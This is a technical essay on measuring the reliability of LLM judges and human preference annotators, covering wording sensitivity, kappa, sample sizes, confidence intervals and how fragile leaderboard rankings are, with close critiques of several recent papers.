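Suppose an LLM judge picks answer A to the armed robbery prompt 70 percent of the time. If an evaluator asks twice in the same words, the two verdicts will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent. An evaluator who asks once with "Pick the better answer" and once with "Choose whichever answer is better" could see 42 percent of such verdicts change even if the new wording has no effect. Every rewording test therefore needs a control that repeats each item with the same wording. Only disagreement above the control's rate is evidence that the wording had an effect.

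Let $p$ be the probability that the judge picks A under one wording and $q$ the probability under another. If the verdicts are independent, then

$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement across wordings}} \;-\; \underbrace{\big[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,\big]}_{\text{average disagreement within a wording}} \;=\; (p-q)^2$$

If the new wording lowers the chance of A from 0.7 to 0.5, verdicts disagree 50 percent of the time between the two wordings and an average of 46 percent of the time between repeated runs of the same wording. The excess disagreement is only 4 points, although the chance of A fell by 20. An evaluator who looks only at changed verdicts could easily dismiss a wording that matters, so it helps to compare A's win rate under each wording as well. Changed verdicts are still useful because, if a wording helps A on some prompts and hurts it on others, the shifts cancel in the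 average win rate but add to the excess disagreement.

An LLM judge can give different verdicts when it sees the same item with the same wording more than once. The evaluator can nearly eliminate this disagreement by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Human judges have no such setting. They can also remember their first answer, so repeated items have to be spaced far apart.

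### Kappa

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one verdict dominates. If a judge says "yes" to 95 percent of items, two runs will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of them even if the judge hands out its answers at random. Kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

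$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two runs agree on 92 percent of items, κ is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.16. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the same 92 percent agreement would give a κ of 0.84.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If four of five raters say "yes" and one says "no", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so the item contributes 0.6 to $p_o$. The raters can be five people, five runs of one judge, or one judge working from five wordings. Unweighted kappa treats scores of 7 and 8 out of 10 as the same complete disagreement as 7 and 1.

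### Five wordings of each instruction

Gera and colleagues, who found that the form of the judging instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of LLM, compared different ways of judging, such as rating one answer or comparing two. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to keep the task the same and change only the words. They took existing judging instructions for six kinds of task and had Claude 3 Opus reword each one in four ways. In one wording, for example, the LLM has to judge whether a response is understandable, and in another, whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Five LLMs then judged items from 12 datasets under all five wordings.

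These judges evaluated one answer at a time, giving either a yes or no or a score from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so the results apply only indirectly to pairwise preferences.

For the control, each LLM judged 100 items five times with the same wording at a temperature close to zero. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. The table gives the agreement across the five wordings, averaged over the five judges:

| What the judge assessed | Reply | Average κ | Least and most stable judge |
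|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence supports an answer | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55, 0.90 |
| Whether an answer is correct, given a reference answer | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20, 0.85 |
| Whether a response is interesting | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15, 0.55 |
| Whether a response is specific to the conversation | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| How much of a reference answer's content a response conveys | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.54 |
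| Whether a response is understandable | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15, 0.60 |
| Overall quality of an open-ended answer | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20, 0.42 |
| Overall quality of a response in a dialogue | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16, 0.41 |

The overall average is 0.40. The paper's text describes a steeper fall, from 0.89 to 0.24, without defining the second figure. The paper probably calculated 0.24 by treating every combination of judge and wording as a separate rater. The accompanying chart's caption mentions low consistency across both models and wordings, and the text's breakdown (0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for ratings) is well below the table's figures for single judges (0.34 and 0.46). Disagreement between two LLMs about an answer would lower such a figure even if the wording affected neither of them. Since the control repeats each LLM separately, the fair comparison is between 0.89 and 0.40.

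Even a kappa of 0.40 exaggerates how many verdicts changed on the yes/no tasks, where the verdict under the original wording matched the majority verdict across the five wordings 94.7 percent of the time. That match is partly built in, because the original wording is one of the five votes, but it suggests that most items got the same reply under most wordings. When nearly all replies are the same, a few changes are enough to lower kappa.

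### Whether the wordings meant the same

Subasic and colleagues asked three annotators to rate whether each pair of wordings called for the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The wordings for rating open-ended answers differ more than this suggests. The original lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail as criteria, another lists accuracy and completeness, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A judge that scores a clear but shallow answer higher under the third wording than under the original is following its instructions. For this task, the experiment is therefore closer to a context test than to a rewording test, and its κ of 0.28 doesn't show that the judges were unreliable.

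The instructions for checking correctness are much closer paraphrases. Every version requires all the information in the reference answer, singles out numbers and dates, and allows extra material. Agreement still averaged only 0.47, which is better evidence that wording alone can change a judge's marks. Agreement also differed greatly between judges, at 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and only 0.20 for Qwen3-VL.

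An automatic measure of similarity in meaning did not predict which wordings would produce similar verdicts (the correlation was −0.11). But the similarity scores all fell between about 0.92 and 0.95, too narrow a range to reveal much, and the measure is apparently not sensitive to a change of criterion, since it scored these quality instructions as nearly identical. The team also looked for features that made instructions more dependable, such as a stated role for the judge, a list of criteria or a formal tone, but none consistently raised agreement between LLMs.

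### Comparisons with people, newer models and ordinary randomness

Ten freelance annotators judged 650 items under the same wordings, with at least three people per item. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, twice the LLMs' average. However, Subasic and colleagues describe the human figures as "normalized to 0–1" without explaining how. Kappa can range from −1 to 1. If they rescaled that range to 0–1, the reported 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60, and the human advantage would shrink by half.

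Unlike the LLM study, the human study also had no control in which the same annotator judged an item twice with the same wording. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between annotators, so the figure can't isolate the effect of wording. The team cites earlier work in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement among annotators by 0.09 to 0.11, compared with about 0.5 for its LLM judges. Wording probably affects people less than LLM judges, but the tasks differed, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

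There is little evidence about how sensitive the newest judges are to wording. The main experiment used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A smaller comparison measured GPT-5.1's agreement with GPT-4o (κ = 0.82 on factual tasks and 0.25 on summaries). This doesn't show that newer judges are equally sensitive, because two models can disagree with each other even if each gives the same verdicts however the prompt is worded.

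In a control at a temperature of 0.7, five runs with the same wording had a κ of 0.39, almost the same as the average across different wordings at a temperature near zero. An evaluator who samples the judge at ordinary temperatures may therefore already have as much inconsistency as a change of wording would cause. The team reworded the instructions only at the low temperature, so it did not measure how much inconsistency rewording would add at 0.7.

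### When a new wording reorders the candidates

Subasic and colleagues also had one judge mark four candidate models under all five wordings, using 100 items per task. For the quality of everyday conversation, every wording gave the same ranking. For factual correctness on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, the average Kendall correlation between two wordings' rankings was 0.18, so on average about 2.5 of the six pairs of candidates switched order between wordings. Depending on the wording, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. For summaries, the correlation was 0.64.

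This is the reverse of what the kappas would suggest, since judges were more consistent about correctness than about open-ended quality. Both results can hold because a change in wording can lower kappa without changing the ranking. If a new wording makes the judge one mark harsher on every candidate, hardly any marks stay the same and kappa drops sharply, but the candidates keep their order. Rankings can also change even when kappa is high. If four strong models answer factual questions almost equally well, a few changed marks can reorder them. Ranks don't show how close the candidates were, and if their average marks differed by only a few hundredths of a point, it would be reasonable to treat them as tied under any wording.

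The same reasoning applies to a judge that chooses between two answers. Wording that makes the judge equally stricter on all answers should change few pairwise labels, but wording that makes it give more weight to brevity could flip many of them, even if the average score stays the same. To measure how stable pairwise labels are, an evaluator has to reword a pairwise judge's instructions and count the choices that change.

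### Combining several wordings

No single wording came out best. On three datasets with human ratings, the correlation between the judges' marks and people's was at most 0.02 higher under the best wording than under the original, so hunting for the ideal phrase gains almost nothing. Combining the wordings gained more:

| Correlation with human ratings | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
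| Original wording only | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of the five marks | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Most common of the five marks | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| A mark that at least three wordings agree on | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, or the average if there is no such mark | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the fourth method, which has the highest correlations. Its advantage probably comes partly from leaving out the hard items. Across the rating tasks, no three wordings gave the same mark on 41 percent of items, and people's marks would presumably be hardest to match on those items too. Among the methods that mark every item, plain averaging is best on two of the three datasets. A developer who is free to discard items might still choose the fourth method, but using it to estimate a win rate would change the mix of prompts.

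The variety of wordings may not have produced the gain from averaging. An average of five noisy scores is usually more accurate than a single score, whatever caused the noise. Asking five times with the same wording at a higher temperature might work as well, and the team acknowledges that it didn't make this comparison.

To save money, the team trained a small classifier to predict which items need the extra wordings, and calculated that this would cut the calls per item from 5 to 1.99. The calculation assumes that 69 percent of all items stop after one call, but 69 percent is the share of stable items, those where the original wording matches the majority, that the classifier recognises. On rating tasks, only 44 percent of items are stable. The classifier also wrongly stops 15 percent of unstable items after one call. With both figures included, about 39 percent of items would stop early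 and the average would be about 3 calls, which is still a saving of 40 percent.

### People who contradict themselves

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether annotators' preferences are stable before deciding how to combine them. Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the answers. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache.

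The 44 cases show that large contradictions happen even when the text is unchanged, but not how often, because the team selected them for being contradictory. The paper gives two overall inconsistency rates for PRISM, 19.9 percent in one table and 54.9 percent in another. Neither is a repeat-run control, because the paired ratings only needed to have similar prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs behind the lower rate, only 65 involved the same answer.

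For the effect of wording, the team turned to PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Here the reworded text is the item under judgment, while the judging instructions stay the same. The team found three pairs of prompts that it considered equivalent:

| Subject of the two prompts | Annotators who rated both | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
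| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app by reverse-engineering it | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Over all three pairs, 16.7 percent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute these gaps to the wording, but PluriHarms contains no prompts repeated word for word, so some annotators might have been just as inconsistent without any rewording. That seems a real possibility for the app prompts, whose averages are almost equal. The reactor prompts are better evidence for an effect of wording, because the average was 15 points lower for one version, whereas random inconsistency would raise about as many ratings as it lowered.

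That difference is a mistake only if the two prompts are equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. The version with the higher rating asks how to raise reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which an annotator might read as a reckless way to pursue an engineering goal. One of the app prompts rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. The Goldman Sachs prompts are equally harmless but ask different questions, one about senior executives in general and the other about the chief executive.

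Three pairs of prompts are also a very small sample of wordings, however many people rate them. And unstable harm ratings don't necessarily mean that choices between two answers are unstable. An annotator whose ratings vary by 30 points might still pick the same answer every time when shown both.

The paper's own survey adds little. Fifteen people rated two reworded pairs, and the average rating shifted significantly for one of them. The paper reports that the averages moved by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but also that only about 13 percent of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. An average shift that large would normally require large changes from more than two people.

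### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated unambiguous items consistently, and that they depend on the wording and the type of content. This rules out a few careless people as the sole cause, but not lapses by people who are usually careful. The link with content is also weaker evidence than it seems, because attention is most likely to lapse on dull items such as "Hello". The team attributes four of the 44 PRISM cases to confusion or inattention, including a score of 91 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message.

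Another objection accepts the inconsistency but treats it as a statistical problem. A Bradley-Terry model can have an extra parameter for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty, so that unreliable labels count for less. The team agrees that such models exist, but replies that they treat random answers and answers that depend on the wording as the same kind of unreliability. An answer that depends on the wording, unlike a random one, contains some information about the annotator's values if the wording is known.

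The team adds that annotators whose ratings varied more within a type of harm also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13.2 points on average. A statistical model that includes a leniency term for each annotator could account for that, so this part of the reply is not decisive. The first part is stronger, because a statistical model can estimate how unstable a label is, but with one answer per item it cannot reveal that half the annotators understood the question differently.

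### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used wording to steer people's choices. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. They then saw pairs of short paths with the same starting point and number of moves, and chose one path from each pair.

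There are at least two reasonable ways to choose between paths. One is to compare their partial return, the total points scored along each path, and another is to compare their regret, the points lost compared with the best possible play. Suppose one path makes three moves straight towards the destination, and the other makes three moves directly away from it but collects two coins. The first has scored −3 and the second −1, so the second has the higher partial return. But the second now needs six more moves than the first to reach the destination, so it will finish 4 points behind. Its regret is therefore 4, while that of the first path is 0.

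In the control condition, the team asked people, "Which path do you prefer?" In two other conditions, the team asked a question that encouraged people to choose by partial return or by regret. In another version of the experiment, the results of some moves were random. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, and the team assigned people to conditions at random, so a systematic difference between conditions would come from how people applied the rules, not from what they wanted.

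The new questions moved people's choices towards the intended criterion, but the effect was statistically significant only for some criteria in some versions of the game. The effect was more reliable when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each path's partial return or regret, or trained people to calculate it. Both methods moved choices significantly towards the intended criterion, whether it was partial return or regret.

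The experiment shows that people can use different criteria to decide what they "prefer", and that the question they are asked can influence which one they use. It is less clear how strongly this applies to preference datasets, because people were comparing moves in a game with known scores. The team points out that the criteria it studied largely coincide when people compare single answers from a language model. Comparing those answers raises other ambiguities, such as whether "better" means more accurate or more pleasant.

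### What to do with an unstable label

An annotator who picks answer A seven times out of ten, whatever the wording, may have a weak preference plus some noise. Reward-model training can use such labels, since the Bradley-Terry model translates a 70 percent chance of winning into a score difference of 0.85. The way to handle the noise is to collect more votes on the pair and record the proportion instead of only the winner. If the votes are close to even, a "tie" or "unsure" option means people don't have to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues advise leaving out labels for exchanges like "Hello", where they believe no preference exists.

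Leaving out inconsistent annotators is riskier. In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent half would raise the average harm rating by about 6.6 points, which is half the difference between the two halves' average ratings. PluriHarms measures inconsistency by how much a person's ratings vary within one type of harm, relative to how much they vary overall. Someone who sees real differences between mild and serious cases of the same harm could therefore look inconsistent and be excluded.

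More votes don't help when the criterion is unclear. If some annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting, a larger sample only measures more precisely how many people read it each way. Repeating items can't reveal the disagreement, because a person who always reads the word the same way will answer consistently. Detecting it takes interviews in which a few annotators explain their choices, or separate questions about accuracy and tone. The developer then has to decide which criterion the label should represent and state it in the instructions. The criterion also has to be easy to apply. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in one game and tested them in another, training on partial return carried over but training on regret, a more difficult criterion, did not, possibly because the training had tired people out.

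Annotators sometimes form a preference while answering. One person in PRISM gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A stricter instruction, such as "penalise evasive answers", would make the label more stable, but it would do so by imposing the developer's view on a question the annotator had not settled. To find out what people think, it is better to ask in several wordings and keep the spread of answers, or to ask about balance and directness separately.

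A developer can find out which problem a dataset has by repeating some items word for word and rewording others. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and rewording another 10 to 15 percent. Repeating 5 percent adds about $250 to a $5,000 job. Ghafouri and colleagues would accept "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a criterion. By that rule, the quality instructions in the experiment by Subasic and colleagues would not count as equivalent.

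If labels change about as often when an item is repeated word for word as when it is reworded, the wording is probably not the cause. The cause could still be noise or preferences formed while answering, since the Kanye West scores came from identical text. Having annotators write a sentence justifying each label, as HelpSteer3-Preference required, can help to tell these two apart. An annotator who first praises an answer as balanced and later marks it down as evasive has changed criteria, while one who gives the same reason for opposite verdicts has more likely made a mistake.

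## What a small annotated dataset can show

Human judgments are expensive, so many comparisons of candidate models use a hundred or fewer. If people like two candidates equally well, chance alone will give one of them a win rate of at least 56 percent in about 27 percent of studies with a hundred judgments. Before interpreting such a lead, an evaluator needs to know how many judgments it takes to distinguish a real difference from chance.

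### How many judgments a margin needs

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when random sampling is the only source of error. For $n$ independent win-or-loss judgments and a true win rate $W$, it is $\sqrt{W(1-W)/n}$. When $W$ is near 50 percent, the standard error is about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and 2.5 for 400.

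Evaluators usually plan for a 5 percent significance level and 90 percent power. The significance level is the risk of announcing a difference between equal candidates. To keep it at 5 percent, the estimate has to lie at least 1.960 standard errors from 50 percent before it counts as a difference. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Since 90 percent of estimates lie above a point 1.282 standard errors below the true win rate, that point has to reach the threshold. The preference margin δ must therefore equal 1.960 + 1.282 = 3.242 standard errors:

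$$\delta = \frac{3.242}{2\sqrt{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n = \frac{3.242^2}{4\,\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many judgments. By the same formula, the smallest margin that a study with $n$ judgments can reliably detect is $1.62/\sqrt{n}$, or about 16 points with 100 judgments and 7 with 500.

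*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) reports a double-blind evaluation of its training method on "107 real human samples". If each sample is one independent judgment, a study of this size can reliably detect only win rates of about 66 percent or more.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. If the true win rate is 56 percent, a study with 100 judgments has about a 22 percent chance of a significant result in the right direction. The estimate has to reach about 60 percent to be significant, so any such result puts the margin above 50 percent at about 10 points or more, when the true margin is 6.

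Looking at the results early can raise the false positive rate. An evaluator who tests after every 100 judgments, up to 500, and stops at the first significant result will find a false difference about 14 percent of the time, instead of the 5 percent expected from a single test at the end.

The formula counts only wins and losses. If 20 percent of comparisons are ties and the evaluator drops them, they need about 910 comparisons to get 731 decisive judgments. Counting each tie as half a win also requires about 910, because the margin shrinks from 6 points to 4.8 but the verdicts vary less.

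### Margins on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) applies the formula to 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, each with at least 200 decisive votes. Many of these pairs match a strong model with a weak one, so the median margin is 32 points, which takes only 26 judgments to detect. Six pairs have margins of 10 points or less, with a median of 7.2 points, which takes 506 judgments to detect.

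The formula gives 263 judgments for a pair with a margin of 10 points and 26,300 for a pair with a margin of 1 point, so it doesn't support Lee's summary that margins up to 10 points imply at least 500 judgments. The figure of 500 applies to the median of the six pairs.

The study also covers 15 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with expert judgments. The published figures don't support Lee's argument that such curated prompts produce larger margins and so make differences easier to detect. The median margin is 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena, and near-ties make up 20 percent and 18 percent of the pairs, respectively. The two benchmarks mostly compare different models, so these figures can't prove that curated prompts produce smaller margins either.

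Lee's better evidence comes from pairs of models that appear on both benchmarks. For these pairs, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench (0.102 against 0.066). But almost every Arena prompt has only one vote, so the Arena figure also includes disagreement between voters. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, and Lee lists the variation within questions separately, as 0.015. Adding this to the MT-Bench figure reduces the ratio to about 1.3.

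Lee recommends planning a study by collecting a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula. In the worked example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56 percent, so the full study needs 731 judgments. But the pilot's standard error is 7 points, which is larger than the 6-point margin. The true win rate could easily be 50 percent, in which case no number of judgments would be enough, or 69 percent, in which case about 75 would be.

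A pilot can reveal a very large difference, since 40 wins out of 50 would make any true win rate below 67 percent implausible. For smaller differences, it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would change the decision. A company that would switch models for a win rate of 55 percent should plan for about 1,050 judgments, regardless of the pilot's result.

Choosing prompts strategically rarely reduces this number. Lee proves that when the difference between two candidates is spread across all kinds of prompts, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. If a few kinds account for most of the difference, it can help to screen every kind and then use the remaining judgments on the most promising ones. Replaying this scheme on MT-Bench judgments raised the average power from 6.7 to 8.1 percent. Both figures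 are close to 5 percent, the rate at which the test would report a difference if there were none. The result also describes only the prompts kept after screening, which may not match the mix that users send.

### Confidence intervals and null results

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies. The simplest version for a win rate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 280 wins in 500 judgments, a win rate of 56 percent, the interval is 51.6 to 60.4 percent.

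This version fails for small samples and lopsided results. With 19 wins out of 20, the interval runs from 85 to 105 percent. With 20 out of 20, its width is zero, which would mean the candidate is certain never to lose. The formula calculates the standard error from the estimate itself, which makes a result near 100 percent look far too precise.

The Wilson interval calculates a separate standard error for each possible true win rate $W$. It keeps every $W$ that satisfies

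$$|\hat{W} - W| \le z\sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $W$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{W} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{W}(1-\hat{W})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The 95 percent Wilson interval for the win rate is 76 to 99 percent for 19 wins out of 20, and 84 to 100 percent for 20 out of 20. For 280 wins out of 500, it is 51.6 to 60.3 percent, almost the same as the interval from the simpler normal approximation.

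An interval also shows why failing to find a difference isn't evidence of equality. If a candidate wins 53 of 100 comparisons, the Wilson interval runs from 43 to 63 percent, which is compatible with equal candidates but also with a 12-point lead. Lee makes the same point about null results on Chatbot Arena, which often reflect too few votes.

Showing that two candidates are practically equal takes a different test. The evaluator first decides which margin is too small to matter, such as 3 points, and then checks whether the whole interval lies between 47 and 53 percent. Passing this test requires about 1,070 judgments even if the estimate is exactly 50 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of passing when the candidates really are equal, the evaluator needs about 3,600 judgments.

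### Several judgments on one prompt

All these calculations assume independent judgments. If ten annotators compare the same two answers to the armed robbery prompt, their verdicts are likely to be similar, because one answer may be better. The tenth verdict then adds less information than a verdict on a new prompt would.

The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this resemblance. It is 0 if verdicts on the same prompt are no more alike than verdicts on different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. If a candidate wins 72 percent of the time on half the prompts and 28 percent on the other half, ρ is about 0.2. With $m$ judgments on every prompt and $n$ in total, the effective sample size is

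$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 500 judgments on 50 prompts, $m$ is 10. With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 500 judgments are equivalent to about 179 independent ones. The interval around a 56 percent win rate widens from 51.6–60.4 to 48.7–63.3 percent, which includes 50, so the evaluator can no longer claim that the candidate is ahead.

Hiring more annotators for the same 50 prompts can't raise the effective sample size above 50/ρ, which is 250 here. A 6-point margin requires an effective sample size of 731, which would take about 2,050 judgments on 205 prompts, or one judgment on each of 731 prompts. Repeated judgments are still useful for measuring annotator disagreement or building a reliable answer key for a reward model.

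The wider interval applies when the prompts represent a larger population of requests. If we care only about these 50 prompts and the answers already collected, there is no uncertainty from sampling them, and the interval narrows to about 52.1–59.9 percent.

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, but they can avoid the formula by resampling whole prompts. They draw 50 prompts at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the win rate using all the judgments on each prompt drawn. They repeat this a thousand times, and the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the win rates is the 95 percent confidence interval.

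Lee reports that correlation within prompts made almost no difference on Chatbot Arena. This was inevitable because more than 99.9 percent of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. The result is not evidence about datasets that do repeat prompts. Lee also identified repeats by prompt ID, so nearly identical questions from two users would count as separate prompts.

A correlation shared by all the judgments is more damaging. Lee calculates that if every pair of judgments had a correlation of just 0.001, no number of them would be enough to detect a 5-point margin with 90 percent power, because that requires an effective sample size of 1,051 and the effective sample size would never exceed 1/0.001 = 1,000. Such a correlation could arise if the same few people, with the same tastes, made every judgment.

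### Seven annotators and everyone else

For *WORLDJEN*, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) collected 2,696 votes on six models that generate videos. Each model made one video for each of 50 prompts, and annotators chose the better video in every possible pair without knowing which model had made which. Many studies of language models use the same design.

Seven people cast all the votes. Three of them, including a co-author, judged all 750 pairs and cast 83 percent of the votes. Because of this imbalance, the seven are equivalent to about four equally active annotators.

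The study fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and calculates intervals by resampling individual votes. Google's Veo 3.1 Fast leads with a score of 1614 and an interval of 1595 to 1635. The interval describes how much the score would vary if the same seven people had cast a different random set of votes on the same prompts, but not how much it would change with other annotators or prompts.

The results could well depend on who the annotators were. Different annotators chose the same video only 66.9 percent of the time. When the co-author repeated all 750 comparisons, the new choices matched the original ones 89.7 percent of the time. The co-author may be unusually consistent or forgetful, so this figure may not hold for all seven annotators, but the gap suggests that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste, which more votes from the same people wouldn't average away.

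The prompts also seem to add considerable uncertainty. An automated judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the same videos, and Inbasekar and colleagues did resample whole prompts when they computed the intervals for its scores. Those intervals extend about 55 to 70 points on either side of the score, compared with about 20 for the human votes. The comparison isn't exact, because the automated judge gave only 750 verdicts and separated the models more sharply. But having fewer verdicts would make the intervals less than twice as wide, and they are about three times as wide.

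The paper describes three clearly separated tiers of models. The bottom tier is the most secure, because its model trails the next by 107 points and would lose about 65 percent of direct comparisons with it. The top and middle tiers are 54 points apart, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58 percent, and a different set of annotators or prompts might erase that gap. The automated judge ranked all six models in the same order as the seven human annotators did, so the order is less likely to reflect only their tastes, but both rankings depend on the same 50 prompts.

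The paper also reports that subsamples of 50 prompts reproduced the automated ranking in all 500 attempts. Two of the models were only 5 points apart, with intervals of nearly 60 points on either side, so they should have swapped places often if the subsamples had differed. The ranking probably never changed because each subsample contained all 50 available prompts.

An evaluator can check whether a result depends on particular annotators by leaving out one at a time and refitting the ranking. If removing one person's votes changes the leader, the study can't support a claim about people in general. With seven annotators, passing this check is only weak reassurance, because all seven may differ from the intended users in the same way. The remedy is to recruit a larger group from those users, even if each person judges fewer pairs.

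### A rewording test with 100 items

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers under two wordings of its instructions. The candidate wins 56 comparisons under the original wording and 52 under the new one. Twelve verdicts change, eight from a win to a loss and four from a loss to a win.

The flip rate is 12 percent, with a Wilson interval from 7 to 20 percent. The win rate has moved by 4 points. An exact paired test, the same coin-toss calculation that applies to changes in accuracy, shows whether chance could explain this movement. Twelve tosses produce a split of 8–4 or more uneven with probability

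$$p = 2 \times \frac{495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{4096} \approx 0.39$$

where the numbers in the numerator are the ways of getting 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. A split this uneven is unremarkable. The 95 percent interval for the shift in the win rate runs from about 3 points up to 11 points down.

The test therefore supports the claim that verdicts flip but leaves open whether the win rate shifts. Flips matter to anyone who uses the individual verdicts as training labels, even if they cancel in the average, while someone who only wants to know which candidate is ahead has more reason to care about a shift. Attributing either effect to the wording still requires the control with repeated items.

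The test can rarely detect a shift when few verdicts flip. Twelve flips have to split at least 10–2 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and five flips can't be significant even if all go the same way. If 12 percent of verdicts flip and the true shift is 4 points, detecting it with 90 percent power takes about 790 items. The survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs was much too small to measure an effect like this.

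Using the same prompts for both wordings still saves a lot of work. With separate sets, the evaluator would need about 3,300 prompts per wording to detect the same 4-point shift, because differences between the sets would add to the noise.

### Removing the most influential votes

A ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can still depend on a few of them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing two of them, or 0.003 percent, moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

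There are about 1.65 billion ways to choose two votes from that many, so the team couldn't try them all. Instead, they estimated how the gap between two models' Bradley-Terry scores would change if each vote counted slightly less, and extrapolated to removing the vote entirely. They then removed the votes with the largest estimated effect, refitted all the scores and checked whether the order had changed. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but refitting the scores confirms every change it reports.

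Surprising results have the most influence. A vote's pull on a model's score depends largely on the outcome, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, minus the predicted chance of a win. If the scores give a model a 95 percent chance of winning, this difference is 0.05 for a win and -0.95 for a loss. Both removed votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

This fragility differs from sampling error, which is the variation that would result if another random set of users had voted. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes after seeing the results. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader.

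A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. If one model wins 5,100 of 10,000 votes against another, its lead is barely significant, and removing 201 of its wins, about 2 percent of the votes, would reverse the order. If it wins 510,000 of a million, sampling error is negligible, but removing about 2 percent of the votes, all from its wins, would still reverse the order. At the same win rate, collecting more votes reduces sampling error but doesn't change the share that must be removed to reverse the order.

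Other rankings were less sensitive, though often not by much. The leader changed after removing 28 of 29,845 votes on Vision Arena, where users compare answers about images, and 17 of 109,892 results in a ranking of basketball teams. Unreliable voters can't explain the basketball result. Changing the leader on MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is less sensitive because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But they also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores, so the reason may be that GPT-4 had a bigger lead over Claude v1 than one version of GPT-4 had over another.

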